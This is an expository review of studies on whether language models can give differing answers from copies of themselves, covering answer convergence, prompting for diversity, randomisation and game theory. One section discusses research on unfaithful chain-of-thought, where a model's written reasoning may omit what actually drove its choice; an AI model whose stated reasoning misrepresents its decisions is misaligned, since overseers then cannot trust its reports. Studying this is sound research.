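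These games have far fewer options than an open question about cities or diseases, and the traffic game also gives players a history to react to. We therefore can't infer from them whether a model released in 2026 would beat DeepSeek-R1's 11% on the original questions.

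## Which answers do models choose when they try to be unusual?

The average rates show how often two answers matched, but not what the answers were. Ballestero and colleagues also list the five most common answers to each question, pooling all 16 models. When the models tried to differ, they mostly dropped their usual answer, but many of them then chose the same replacement. The table gives the most common answer to eight of the 12 questions, with its share of all answers:

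| | Models, picking | Models, trying to differ | People, picking | People, trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Tokyo 44.7% | Kyoto and Ulaanbaatar, 16.6% each | Paris 14.4% | Oslo 3.3% |
| Colour | blue 77.5% | teal 26.5% | blue 43.8% | purple 11.5% |
| Shape | triangle 38.5% | pentagon 19.9% | triangle 32.7% | triangle 15.8% |
| Letter | A 27.3% | Q 32.7% | A 41.9% | A 7.3% |
| Month | January 22.8% | September 29.8% | April 12.4% | February 16.7% |
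| Car maker | Toyota 92.1% | Volvo 14.4% | Ford 28.6% | Ford 11.6% |
| Flower | rose 70.9% | sunflower 10.4% | rose 48.6% | rose 9.5% |
| Character trait | empathy 28.4% | empathy 19.9% | honesty 18.1% | honesty 20.2% |

When the models tried to be unusual, Toyota fell from 92.1% of their answers to 8.4% and Tokyo from 44.7% to 2.2%, while teal grew from 2.2% to 26.5%. Sunflower became the most common flower even though its share fell slightly, from 12.6% to 10.4%, only because the share for "rose" fell much further.

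Letters are the clearest case of models converging on a new answer when they try to differ. Q was the most common choice, followed by Z (12.7%), K (11.1%) and X (7.6%). All four are rare in written English, and together they make up 64% of the answers. When the models were trying to match, they chose E, the most common letter in English text, 50.1% of the time. They seem to have used the same knowledge in both games, choosing E because it is common and Q because it is rare, which would lead different models to the same letter in each game.

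On this question, trying to differ didn't help the models as a group. The published shares imply that two answers drawn at random from all the models' answers would match 13% to 15% of the time in the picking condition and 15% to 17% of the time in the divergence condition. Uniform random choice would give 3.8%. Each model may still have varied its own letters more than in the picking condition, but too many models had moved to Q.

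### How much one model can contribute

Each model gave 50 answers to each question, about a sixteenth of the total. A model that always gave the same answer could add about 6 percentage points to that answer's share. Gemma 3 27B, which hardly varied its answers, probably did this on most questions. LeBron James remained the most common athlete, at 13.4%, but three models that always named him could account for that share even if the other 13 never did.

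But one or two models repeating themselves can't explain the largest shares, because at least five models must have chosen Q and at least three must have chosen Ulaanbaatar. Two letters drawn at random from the pool come from the same model about 6% of the time. Even if all of those pairs matched, pairs from different models would still account for at least 9 of the 15 percentage points of agreement.

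Still, the results from the 16 models are not fully independent. DeepSeek built two of its models on Llama and one on Qwen, and the experiment includes other models from both families.

### People spread out

People's most common answer changed on only five of the 12 questions, while the models' changed on at least nine. Ford, cancer, rose, pizza, triangle and A were still the most common answers among people who tried to differ, but their shares were much smaller. The share choosing A fell from 41.9% to 7.3%, or about seven people, and the next most common letters, J, W and Z, had 6.3% each. Oslo was the most common city, chosen by about three people.

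So people did better than the models without choosing more obscure answers. Even an obvious answer like rose does little harm when fewer than one person in ten gives it. Whipple's disease, the models' most common disease, is far more obscure than cancer, but the models named it 7.8% of the time and 9.5% of people named cancer, so it was nearly as likely to cause a collision within its own group.

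People who tried to differ didn't spread out their answers on every question. For example, 20.2% of them chose honesty, compared with 18.1% of people who were just picking an answer.

### Why different models have the same defaults

Different models tend to give similar answers even when there is no game. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the researchers sent 100 requests with no single right answer, based on real chatbot conversations, 50 times each to more than 70 models. They compared the responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. Responses to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and for pairs of different models it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3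 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a range of phone cases.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may train their models on overlapping data, or that text written by one model may end up in another's training data. They leave the cause open because the companies don't publish enough about how they train their models.

The size of the effect is also in dispute. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that unrelated requests set too low a baseline, because two responses to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if they express different ideas. They found that same-request pairs expressing different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs were above 0.8. The original same-request pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of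 the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

The experiment with the 12 questions largely avoids both problems. It counts identical short answers instead of measuring similarity, and it includes people, with precautions to keep them from using chatbots. In the picking condition, different models still gave the same answer much more often than different people did. This is good evidence that models share defaults for short answers, however one interprets the longer texts.

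Schaeffer and colleagues also found something similar to the move from A to Q. Asked for a metaphor about time, 15 recent models compared it to a river in 80.5% of responses. In a related test on 12 topics, the researchers told the models to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. Among responses that could be sorted by idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The count isn't conclusive, because many more responses couldn't be classified under the new prompt, and some of those may contain new ideas.

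None of this directly explains why the models share their *second* choices. A plausible but apparently untested guess is that their training text contains stock examples of unusual things as well as common ones. People who want to mention a remote capital or a rare letter also have favourites, such as Ulaanbaatar and Q, and a model trained on enough of their writing would learn to use the same examples.

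### Two analyses of the reasoning text

Most of the models wrote something before answering, and Ballestero and colleagues analysed that text in two ways.

In one method, the researchers split the models' text into sentences and kept those containing a word connected with salience, obscurity or randomness, such as "popular", "rare" or "coin". Because a sentence may mention a popular answer in order to reject it, they also wrote six sample sentences in favour of choosing a salient answer and six in favour of avoiding one, and did the same for obscure and random answers. They converted these samples into embeddings and averaged each set of six to get six reference points. They then assigned each sentence from a model to the category of the nearest reference point.

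In the picking and coordination conditions, the great majority of these sentences favoured salient answers. In the divergence condition, most were about obscurity. The result is plausible, but the method is crude. Embeddings can place "choose something rare" close to "avoid something rare" because the wording is similar, even though the plans are opposite. Verbose models also have more influence on the result if every sentence has equal weight. Phi-4's reasoning version and DeepSeek-R1 wrote half of the sentences in the divergence condition.

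The other method uses a second language model as a judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each text as a whole, knowing the question but not the condition or which model had written it, and chose one of eight categories for its main strategy. The examples here are invented:

| Category | An argument that would fit it |
|---|---|
| Primary salience | Tokyo is the first city that comes to mind. |
| Secondary salience | The other player will think of Tokyo first. |
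| Higher-order salience | The other player will expect me to think of Tokyo. |
| Schelling salience | Paris is the standard choice for anyone trying to match. |
| Obscurity | Hardly anyone would name Ulaanbaatar. |
| Higher-order obscurity | Ulaanbaatar is the obvious obscure city, so Kyoto is safer. |
| Randomisation | I'll list twenty cities and pick one at random. |
| Not mentioned | There is no reason, or none of the above. |

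The judge most often chose "not mentioned" or primary salience in the picking condition, secondary or Schelling salience in the coordination condition, and obscurity or higher-order obscurity in the divergence condition. The judge's instructions describe higher-order obscurity with phrases such as "uncommon, but not too rare".

That phrase fits Kyoto, Volvo and September fairly well, while Ulaanbaatar and Whipple's disease seem simply obscure. The match is only suggestive, because the published results report the categories by condition and by model, not by answer. If it is right, some models took an extra level-k step by avoiding answers that other players would choose for their obscurity, but then collided on the answers they chose instead.

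### A rise of 68 points and a fall of 31

From picking to divergence, the share of texts in the relevant strategic categories rose by 68 percentage points, but agreement between copies fell by only 31. Ballestero and colleagues conclude that the models often describe the right strategy even where they perform badly.

However, the two figures aren't on the same scale. Agreement started at 58%, so it could have fallen by at most about 56 points, not 68. A rise in strategic reasoning also needn't reduce agreement by the same amount. If a model switches from always saying Tokyo without explanation to always saying Ulaanbaatar because it is obscure, its strategic reasoning rises by 100 points and its agreement rate doesn't change. In the coordination game, which the models played very well, the strategic categories also rose by 68 points, but agreement rose by only 14.

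The rise in strategic reasoning is also partly due to the prompts. The picking prompt doesn't mention another player, so models have little strategy to write about. Seven of the 16 models wrote ten sentences or fewer across all 600 of their picking answers. Strategic text was therefore likely to increase a lot once the prompt described a game, even if the models' choices had barely changed.

Many models wrote about avoiding common answers but then gave the same answer as other copies of themselves. The strategy may have been right but poorly carried out, or the written reasoning may have had little to do with how the models chose.

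### Right aim, wrong action

There is good evidence from other tasks that a model can reason correctly and then act against that reasoning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave small and medium-sized Gemma 2 models a row of buttons with unknown rewards. A good player has to try the unfamiliar buttons before settling on one. The models' reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they still chose the button with the best rewards so far. With ten buttons, the larger models tried only 65% of them in 50 turns.

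*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a gap of a different kind, between a model's output and its internal state. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B medical cases written by physicians. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity separated dangerous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, with a score of 98.2% on a measure of how well it ranks them. The model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the dangers. (The paper subtracts one from the other to get a gap of 53 points, but these are different scales as well.)

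*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which discusses how models reason about other minds, lists three possible causes for failures like these. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but use it only when asked, or it may have the relevant information but not act on it. The prompt in the divergence game never suggests choosing something obscure, so only the first and third causes could explain the failures of models that thought of doing so themselves.

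But the comparison with the buttons is limited. Correct reasoning there identifies a particular button, so anyone can check whether the model pressed it. Many cities fit the plan "choose an obscure city", so a model that names Ulaanbaatar has followed it. Against a copy of the model, the plan itself is flawed, so Ballestero and colleagues give the models a little too much credit when they call it the right strategy.

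### Whether the text reflects the choice

Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) stresses that measured faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model. It notes that one favourable comparison, which included DeepSeek-R1, tested only whether the models' reasoning mentioned the hints they had followed in multiple-choice questions. A good result on that test is weak evidence that a model's reasoning text shows how it picks a city.

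*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four tests from earlier work by Lanham and colleagues: asking for the answer before any reasoning, adding mistakes to the reasoning, paraphrasing it, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same with filler, the reasoning wasn't necessary. *Position* (2026) describes another test, which changes whatever the model said was decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

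The divergence experiment contains a rough version of that last test. Models that were trying to differ wrote about avoiding common answers, and when the prompt rewarded matching instead, their most common choice changed from Q to E. So the stated aim is probably related to the choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) offers more direct evidence that reasoning text can influence a decision. In its experiments, models moved around simple maps written as text. When the researchers inserted the beginning of the reasoning from a different decision and forced the model to act, the model acted in line with the inserted text.

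*Lie to Me* cites work showing that models can appear faithful while omitting key factors from their reasoning. A model may truthfully write that it wants a rare letter without saying why it chose Q rather than J. This omission matters because collisions depend on the specific letter, and neither analysis of the text examined how the model got from wanting a rare letter to choosing that one.

The insertion method could help to find out. Researchers could take the reasoning from a run that ended in Q, cut it off before it mentions any letter, and have the model complete it 50 times. If most completions still chose Q, the text about obscurity would be doing little to make the copies choose different letters. Researchers could then repeat the test with the opening of a different run. If that produced a different favourite, the reasoning before any letter is named would already be leading copies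 to different answers.

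## Which wordings of the prompt make models choose less common answers?

The divergence prompt doesn't mention common or rare answers. It states a reward for differing, and the model has to work out for itself that a popular answer is risky. Other wordings leave the model less to work out, or something different. The table gives an invented example of four kinds, using the question about cities:

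| Kind of prompt | Example | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for differing | "Another LLM is naming a city too. You both earn a reward only if the names differ." | What the other player is likely to say, and what to say instead |
| Direct instruction | "Name a city that few others would name." | Which cities are common answers |
| Description of the other player | "The other player is an identical copy of you." | How this player will choose, and whether that changes the best way to play |
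| Persona | "You are a 31-year-old teacher." | What such a person would say |

A model that is directly told to choose an uncommon answer can do so without thinking about rewards or opponents, as long as it knows which answers are common. A description of the other player matters only if the reward depends on that player. A persona doesn't call for any strategy, but it can still change the result if different runs get different personas.

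A wording that makes answers more unusual doesn't necessarily help copies to differ, as the models' move from A to Q showed.

### Telling the model who the other player is

Ballestero and colleagues repeated both games, but described the other player as either "another person" or "another person, who is using an identical copy of you" instead of "another LLM".

Telling a model that the other players are copies of itself should be more useful than telling it that they are people, because a model that thinks this through should stop looking for a clever answer and choose at random. Telling it that the others are people only changes whose habits it should think about.

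The researchers estimated the effect of each wording by comparing every model with itself on the same questions. The table shows the change in self-agreement in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses:

| | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | +1.7 (1.4) | −2.0 (2.4) |
| Person | +0.9 (1.1) | +1.2 (1.5) |

None of these changes is statistically significant. The standard error is 2.4, so the copy wording could plausibly improve divergence by up to about 7 points or worsen it by up to about 3. Even a 7-point improvement would leave the models at about 20%, compared with 4% for people.

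The models' reasoning seems to reflect the change in wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sorted the reasoning texts by strategy, also recorded the assumptions each text contained about the other player. When a text mentioned the other player's identity, it usually matched the prompt: another language model in the main experiment, a copy in the copy condition and a human in the person condition. The copy wording also changed what the models wrote about strategy in both games. In the divergence game they wrote more about randomising and slightly less about obscurity, which is the right adjustment against a copy. In the coordination game they wrote less about guessing what would occur to the other player and more about finding the one answer that stands out. The person wording changed little in the texts apart from the identity they mentioned.

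So on average the copy wording improved what the models wrote more than the answers they chose. But the five models without built-in reasoning, which had done worse in the main experiment, agreed significantly less often in the divergence game after learning that they faced a copy. Average agreement across all 16 models fell by only 2 points, so the other 11 can't have improved much. If agreement among the five fell by more than 6.4 points on average, it must have risen slightly among the rest.

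The weaker models may have played better because they had not considered that they might be facing a copy until the prompt told them, or because the new wording made some of them write more. Across 600 divergence answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 265 sentences of reasoning to 1,601, Llama 3.3 from 1,815 to 3,826, and Phi-4 from 1,755 to 3,750. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote slightly less, and GPT-4o still wrote almost nothing. Longer reasoning alone could have made the first three models' answers more varied. The reasoning models also wrote more, with DeepSeek-R1 going from about 107,000 sentences to 177,000, but they already wrote at length, so the extra text may have added little variety. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking for longer reasoning without mentioning a copy.

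The copy prompt is also slightly unclear. It mentions both a person and a copy without saying which of them makes the choice, and it doesn't say that the copy will receive the same instructions. A model could reasonably think that the person will ask the copy for something else. Mentioning a person had little effect by itself, so including one probably did no harm, but a clearer prompt might have a larger effect.

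In the person condition, the researchers told each model to expect a person but still scored it against other runs of itself. A model that believed the prompt might sensibly pick one answer that people rarely give and repeat it every time. This would have worked well against the real participants, because even Oslo, the most common city among people trying to differ, would have matched only 3.3% of them. But a model that always said Oslo would get the worst possible score against its own copies. The result therefore doesn't show that the models ignored being told to expect a person, or that they would have played badly against people.

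### Giving each run a persona

Personas are a common way to get more varied answers from one model. Ballestero and colleagues randomly selected 50 of their human participants and wrote a prompt for each, describing the person's age, gender, race or ethnicity, occupation and education. They instructed the model to answer as this person realistically would, avoid exaggerated stereotypes, and not mention being an AI. They then gave the game instructions, which described the other player as another person. In each of the three conditions, all 14 models answered every question once per persona.

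In this setup, two runs of the same model have different prompts, so their answers could differ even without randomness. The personas moved the models' results closer to the human ones, but in the divergence game the models still agreed significantly more often than people did. When the researchers paired different models, the personas didn't reduce agreement in the divergence game, and they made the coordination game harder. Different models already tend to answer differently, so adding another source of difference is less useful.

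Personas may help so little partly because they have almost nothing to do with the question. There is no obvious way for a model to use the occupation "teacher" to choose a city or a letter. The instruction to answer realistically also encourages ordinary answers, since a typical teacher and a typical accountant would probably both choose blue as their favourite colour.

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), which examines the use of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, suggests that a model asked to speak for a group gives the answer most likely to be right. If 60% of the group holds one view, that view is the safest guess for any member, so the model gives it nearly every time, even if it has learned that 40% disagree. When the researchers asked GPT-4 what a man would think about abortion, the answers were very uniform. When they added more characteristics, asked about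 each resulting subgroup and combined the answers by weight, the answers varied much more, though only for some questions.

If this is right, a persona leads to an uncommon answer only when the most likely answer *for that persona* is uncommon. For example, a model given the persona of a botanist might name an obscure flower. Demographic profiles of ordinary Americans rarely give the model a reason to answer unusually, and personas chosen for unusual knowledge or tastes might produce more uncommon answers than the ones in this experiment. But they would test something different, because the variety would come from the person who wrote the personas.

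### Telling the model to be different

Direct instructions appear mostly in research on creative writing and brainstorming, where people want varied answers but aren't playing a game.

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tested a general instruction to be original. They wrote 100 requests that have many good answers, such as asking for a riddle, an African capital or the roll of an imaginary die, and gave each one to Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro eight times. In one version, a system prompt (an instruction placed ahead of the user's request) described the model as "a producer of unique answers" that tries to tell every user something new. In another, the researchers paraphrased the request each time. A third kept the model's earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one. Eight of the researchers also answered every request for comparison.

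The system prompt and the paraphrases helped only slightly. Showing the models their earlier answers worked much better, bringing all three from a low starting point to roughly the level of the human group. When asked for a winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, GPT-4o initially named Maryam Mirzakhani in four of five answers, while the eight people named seven different winners.

The successful method doesn't carry over to a divergence game, because a player there can't see what the other has said. Two copies of a model in separate conversations could each reject Tokyo first and Paris second, and then both settle on Kyoto. The method works in brainstorming because each answer comes after a different conversation history. NoveltyBench also counts distinct answers, whereas a divergence game is measured by matching pairs. It uses a trained classifier to identify distinct answers,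 which agreed with human judgements on 79% of a test set (an appendix gives 71%).

A more precise instruction did somewhat better on newer models. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, argue that asking for creativity is vague because it may refer to the quality of one answer, whereas diversity depends on what else the model would have produced. Their control prompt asked for a novel and appropriate response. The test prompt added that the response should "stand out from other responses that might be generated" for the same task. The test prompt resembles the divergence game without the reward, because the model has to imagine other answers it can't see.

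They gave both prompts to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collected 150 responses to each of 12 tasks, which asked for short stories, slogans, and unusual uses for objects such as a shoe or a key. To measure diversity, they converted the responses into embeddings and averaged the distance between every pair. The extra sentence raised this distance by 0.04 for GPT-5.4, 0.05 for Gemini and 0.06 for Claude. The gains were small but statistically reliable, and the automatic quality scores also rose.

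Average distance could increase because only some of the responses changed theme, so the researchers also grouped the responses into clusters of similar ideas and measured how evenly they covered the clusters. With the extra sentence, about 18 responses covered the clusters as evenly as all 150 had without it. This is good evidence that the instruction did more than replace one common answer with another, at least for long and open-ended tasks. One-word answers leave much less room to differ, and a greater distance between two stories doesn't imply any particular agreement rate.

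In the same experiment, giving every run the same answers to avoid, as a prompt like "don't say Tokyo, Paris or London" would, worked worse than giving no examples. When every run saw the same three earlier responses and was told to differ from them, about 24 responses were needed to match the coverage of the control, compared with 18 with no examples. When each run saw its own earlier response, or a small group of responses that included it, about 7 were enough. Different lists push the runs in different directions instead of moving them all away from the same answers.

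The researchers got similar results without examples by having the model plan first. In one call, the model proposed five broad directions for the task, and the researchers divided the 150 responses evenly among them. Together with the request to stand out, this raised the average distance by 0.13 to 0.25, several times as much as the request alone. But here too the runs no longer had the same prompt, and the researchers, not the model, assigned the directions.

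### Rare answers that everyone gives

Other studies suggest that instructions can make individual answers more unusual without making them differ much from one another. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to move models past their first ideas. Certain briefs, keywords and prompting strategies made individual ideas more novel and rarer, but ideas from different models remained much alike and focused heavily on digital technology. This fits the modest effect that Schaeffer and colleagues found when they told models to avoid what most language models would write.

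In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each, without telling them to avoid common answers. Models that did not give the most common answer mostly gave the same runner-up. An instruction that only rules out the most common answer may therefore do little more than make models switch to the runner-up.

Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* gives an informal example. It offered six models the options A, B, C and D and told them that whoever picked the least popular one would win. Five picked C and one picked D. GPT-5.4 explained that A and D attract people who favour the ends and that B feels like a safe random choice, which left C. Any other player could make the same argument. This single vote by six models shows how a sensible argument about what others will choose can lead several players to the same option, but not how often that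 happens.

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have compared a direct instruction to avoid common answers with a reward for differing in the same game. The creativity studies offered no reward, and Ballestero and colleagues never told models to avoid common answers, so we don't know how much of the models' poor score comes from failing to infer that common answers are bad. That failure is probably not the main problem for the models that reasoned at length, since they often wrote about choosing something obscure without being told to. A direct instruction might make more difference for a model like GPT-4o, which wrote almost nothing before answering.

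### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Verbalized sampling is a prompting method that asks a model for a list of answers, each with an estimated probability. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, developed it to counter mode collapse, the tendency of a trained model to return the same few answers. They attribute much of this tendency to a systematic preference for familiar text among the people who rate answers during training. A model that gives the most typical joke when asked for one about coffee may draw on more of what it learned when asked for five with their probabilities. In creative writing, they report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as with a direct request.

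Asking for a list of answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that asks for all possible answers, and found that verbalized sampling did about as well or worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, adding probabilities to the request raised the share of valid answers covered from 92.4% to 93.8% for a small Llama model and lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the original result, which came from a comparison with a request for a single answer.

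Whether the method produces uncommon answers depends on the wording. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) uses a version that prompts the model to sample from the full distribution. If the model did this perfectly, common answers would stay common. Another version, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, prompts the model for answers from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10.

That limit looks well suited to a divergence game. If no answer has a probability above 10%, the agreement rate can't exceed 10% either, because whatever one copy answers, the other has at most a 10% chance of giving the same answer. But this is only guaranteed if the limit holds for the answers the model gives *under this prompt*. A model could correctly estimate that it would say Ulaanbaatar 1% of the time when asked for any city, and then say it 40% of the time when asked for something from the tails. It would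 have followed the instruction, but two copies would both say Ulaanbaatar 16% of the time.

A divergence game also requires choosing one answer from the list of five. Suppose a program draws one at random from each copy's list. If the lists are identical, the copies match 20% of the time. If they share only two of the five cities, the rate falls to 8%. The random draw accounts for part of these low match rates, so a good score wouldn't show that the model had worked out how to play. If the model makes the final choice itself, it may go back to an answer it often gives.

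A prompt can also list the model's favourite answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) includes a prompt that reports the model's own record, for example that it chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, and another that names mode collapse and instructs the model to counteract it. Both prompts are meant to make the model reproduce stated probabilities. In a divergence game, both copies of the model would learn from the same report which answer to avoid, but the report wouldn't give them different alternatives.

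### An illustration: three prompts for one question

Suppose researchers want to know which wording makes a model choose a less common letter of the alphabet. The prompts and results below are invented. All three prompts end with the same instruction to think thoroughly.

- **Reward prompt:** "Name a letter. Another language model is naming one too. You both earn a reward only if the letters differ."
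- **Rarity prompt:** "Name a letter that few language models would name."
- **Copy prompt:** "Name a letter. A copy of you is answering this same prompt. You both earn a reward only if the letters differ."

| Prompt | Share of A | Share of Q | Other letters | Two copies match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 20% | 30% | 50%, spread evenly over 24 letters | 14% |
| Rarity | 0% | 50% | Z 30%, X 20% | 38% |
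| Copy | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.8% each | 3.8% |

The rarity prompt is the most effective at stopping the model from answering A, but it also makes copies of the model most likely to choose the same letter. Against a player who always says A, a model given the rarity prompt would win every time, while one given the reward prompt would lose one time in five. The rarity prompt shows that this model can identify uncommon letters, but it doesn't test whether the model can infer from a reward that they might be useful, because the prompt already includes an instruction to choose them.

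The reward prompt does test that step, but the result is hard to interpret. The model still answers A 20% of the time, despite having the information that A is common. In some runs it may not have drawn any conclusion from the reward. In others it may have reasoned that A is a good choice because everyone else will avoid it. The letters alone don't show which happened, although the reasoning text might.

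Comparing the reward prompt with the copy prompt shows that, in this case, information about the other player reduces agreement to the minimum. The model may have inferred that it should choose at random, or it may simply have written longer and more varied reasoning after reading the word "copy".

None of the three shows whether advice to avoid common letters would help in the game itself. To test this, the researchers would have to add the advice to the reward prompt and change nothing else. If agreement fell below 14%, that would mean the model had failed to work out this strategy, or to act on it, without the advice. If agreement rose, the advice would probably have led more copies to choose Q.

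## Can models choose at random when asked?

Two copies of a model that receive the same prompt do best in a divergence game if each picks every option with equal probability. A model can fail to identify this strategy, or it can identify the strategy but fail to choose randomly.

### Why "at random" doesn't mean "equally likely"

The software that runs a model draws each token at random, using probabilities the model has computed. These are rarely even, so a model asked for a random digit will usually favor some digits over others. Two copies of the model given the same prompt will then match more often than if they chose evenly, just as two dice loaded in the same way match more often than two fair ones.

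Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, measured the loading directly. They asked two small open models for a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability, switched off the reasoning, and recorded the probability of each digit as the first token. They did the same with the base versions of these models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants. The last column, calculated from the published probabilities, is the chance that two copies would name the same digit:

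| | Most likely digit | Second most likely | Two copies match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 31% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, base version | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| OLMo3-7B-Think | 69% | 15% | 51% |
| OLMo3-7B, base version | 14% | 13% | 11% |

The base versions come close to the 10% minimum, so further training seems to cause most of the bias, at least in these two models.

Letting a model reason first doesn't make its choices random. The model usually describes a uniform distribution correctly in its reasoning, but its answers still cluster on a few numbers, such as 7 and 42.

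Some favourites depend on the order of the options. When Gu and colleagues listed the moves as left, right, up, down and fire, the model they tested tended to choose up. When up and down came first, it tended to choose left and right. In both cases the favourites were near the middle of the list. Two copies given the same prompt get the options in the same order, so they share this bias too.

Newer and larger models have the same weakness. The researchers told three Gemini models to act as a security patrol and choose one of four servers to inspect, giving each server an equal chance so that an attacker couldn't exploit their choices. Over 1,024 separate runs, Gemini 3 Flash inspected its least favoured server about 3% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash inspected theirs about 0.1% of the time. An attacker who knew a model's least favoured server would succeed at least 96%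 of the time, compared with 75% if the model chose all four equally often.

### Listing a hundred answers first

Ballestero and colleagues tested how much an explicit instruction to randomise would help. They first asked each model for a list of 100 valid answers to a question, or all of them for letters and months. They then showed the model its own list and told it to pick one entry uniformly at random. Neither prompt mentioned another player or a reward. The researchers repeated both steps 50 times, and compared the results with those from the divergence game:

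| | Two copies match | Two different models match |
|---|---|---|
| Both play the divergence game | 27% | 9% |
| Both pick at random from their lists | 12% | 4% |
| One plays the game, the other picks from a list | 4% | 3% |

The models could list many valid answers. Across the 14 models with published list lengths, most averages were above 90 valid answers on the questions that asked for 100. The lowest was 57, for a small DeepSeek model listing athletes. So an inability to name other cities doesn't explain why a model keeps answering Ulaanbaatar.

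But 12% is still far from random. Two copies choosing evenly from the same 100 answers, or from the 26 letters and 12 months, would agree about 2% of the time on average. The rate would be the same if only one chose evenly, however predictable the other was, so the 4% in the last row also reflects some bias. Ballestero and colleagues accept that the models didn't randomise fully, and attribute part of the improvement in that row to the players' different instructions.

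They conclude that the models could do better in the divergence game, so something other than a lack of ability must explain their poor results. This is fair for the average model, but the best ones had little room to improve. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with itself only 11% of the time in the game, even without being told to randomise.

The experiment also changed two things at once. The model had a long list of candidates and an instruction to choose among them at random, and either alone might have helped. Researchers could separate the two by asking for a list within the divergence game without saying how to choose from it. This would also test whether the model randomises without being told to, which the original experiment can't do because its prompt supplies the strategy.

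### Raising and lowering the temperature

Temperature is another way to change how random the answers are. Ballestero and colleagues repeated all three conditions at the lowest and highest temperatures each model allowed. They did this with ten models, after excluding those that wrote nonsense at the extremes or didn't allow such settings, and one that was no longer available.

At the lowest temperatures, copies agreed significantly more often in all three conditions. At the highest temperatures, they agreed less often in all three, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Even at these extremes, people were still better than the models at differing and worse at matching.

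A higher temperature makes copies match less often whatever the goal is, so a temperature that helps them in the divergence game hurts them in the coordination game. No single temperature is ideal for an agent that sometimes needs to match and sometimes to differ.

High temperatures can't make the choice fair either. For a single token, the most likely option stays the most likely at every temperature, and the probabilities only approach equality as the temperature grows without limit. The output becomes unusable long before that. When Gu and colleagues tried temperatures of up to 10, the answers still failed a statistical test of uniformity, and many were in the wrong format.

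### Do models know when to randomise?

To choose at random, a model must both decide to randomise and be able to do it. Many tests require the model to produce the random choice itself, so a model that tries to randomise but does it badly can look the same as one that never tried. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Lingyu Yang, 2025) avoided this problem by having the system make the random draw. Five models played a game based on a horse race, in which the equilibrium strategy is to be as unpredictable as possible. The weaker models stuck to fixed choices whatever the prompt, while the stronger ones randomised more when the prompt hinted that they should.

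Models' choices also depend on how the prompt describes the game. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), by Ivy Yang and David Zhang, models played two versions of nearly the same game. One prompt called it a variant of matching pennies, a standard example in game theory. The other didn't, and models given that prompt were far less likely to consider the game-theoretic solution. They instead tried to work out what the opponent was thinking, and their choices became erratic. The divergence prompt doesn't name a well-known game either, which may be one reason models wrote more about obscure answers than about choosing at random.

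### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so both need to be unpredictable. The second player has the same goal as a player in a divergence game, but faces an opponent who wants to match.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six recent models a version with unequal prizes. The row player chooses Top or Bottom, the column player chooses Left or Right, and the row player wants to match Top with Left or Bottom with Right. At the lowest stakes, a player earns $20 for the result they want and $10 otherwise. Foster then raised the row player's prize for Top and Left from $20 to $40 or $80.

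In equilibrium, the larger prize doesn't change how often the row player chooses Top, even though it makes Top look attractive. If the row player chooses Top with probability p, the column player earns an average of 20 − 10p dollars from Left and 10 + 10p from Right. These are equal only when p is one half. At any other value, the column player would do better by always choosing one side, which would give the row player a reason to change. The column player adjusts to the larger prize instead, choosing Left only one time in eight when it is $80.

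When the prize was largest, all six models chose Top at least 95% of the time after reasoning. People made the same mistake in an earlier experiment by the economists Goeree and Holt, where 96% chose Top.

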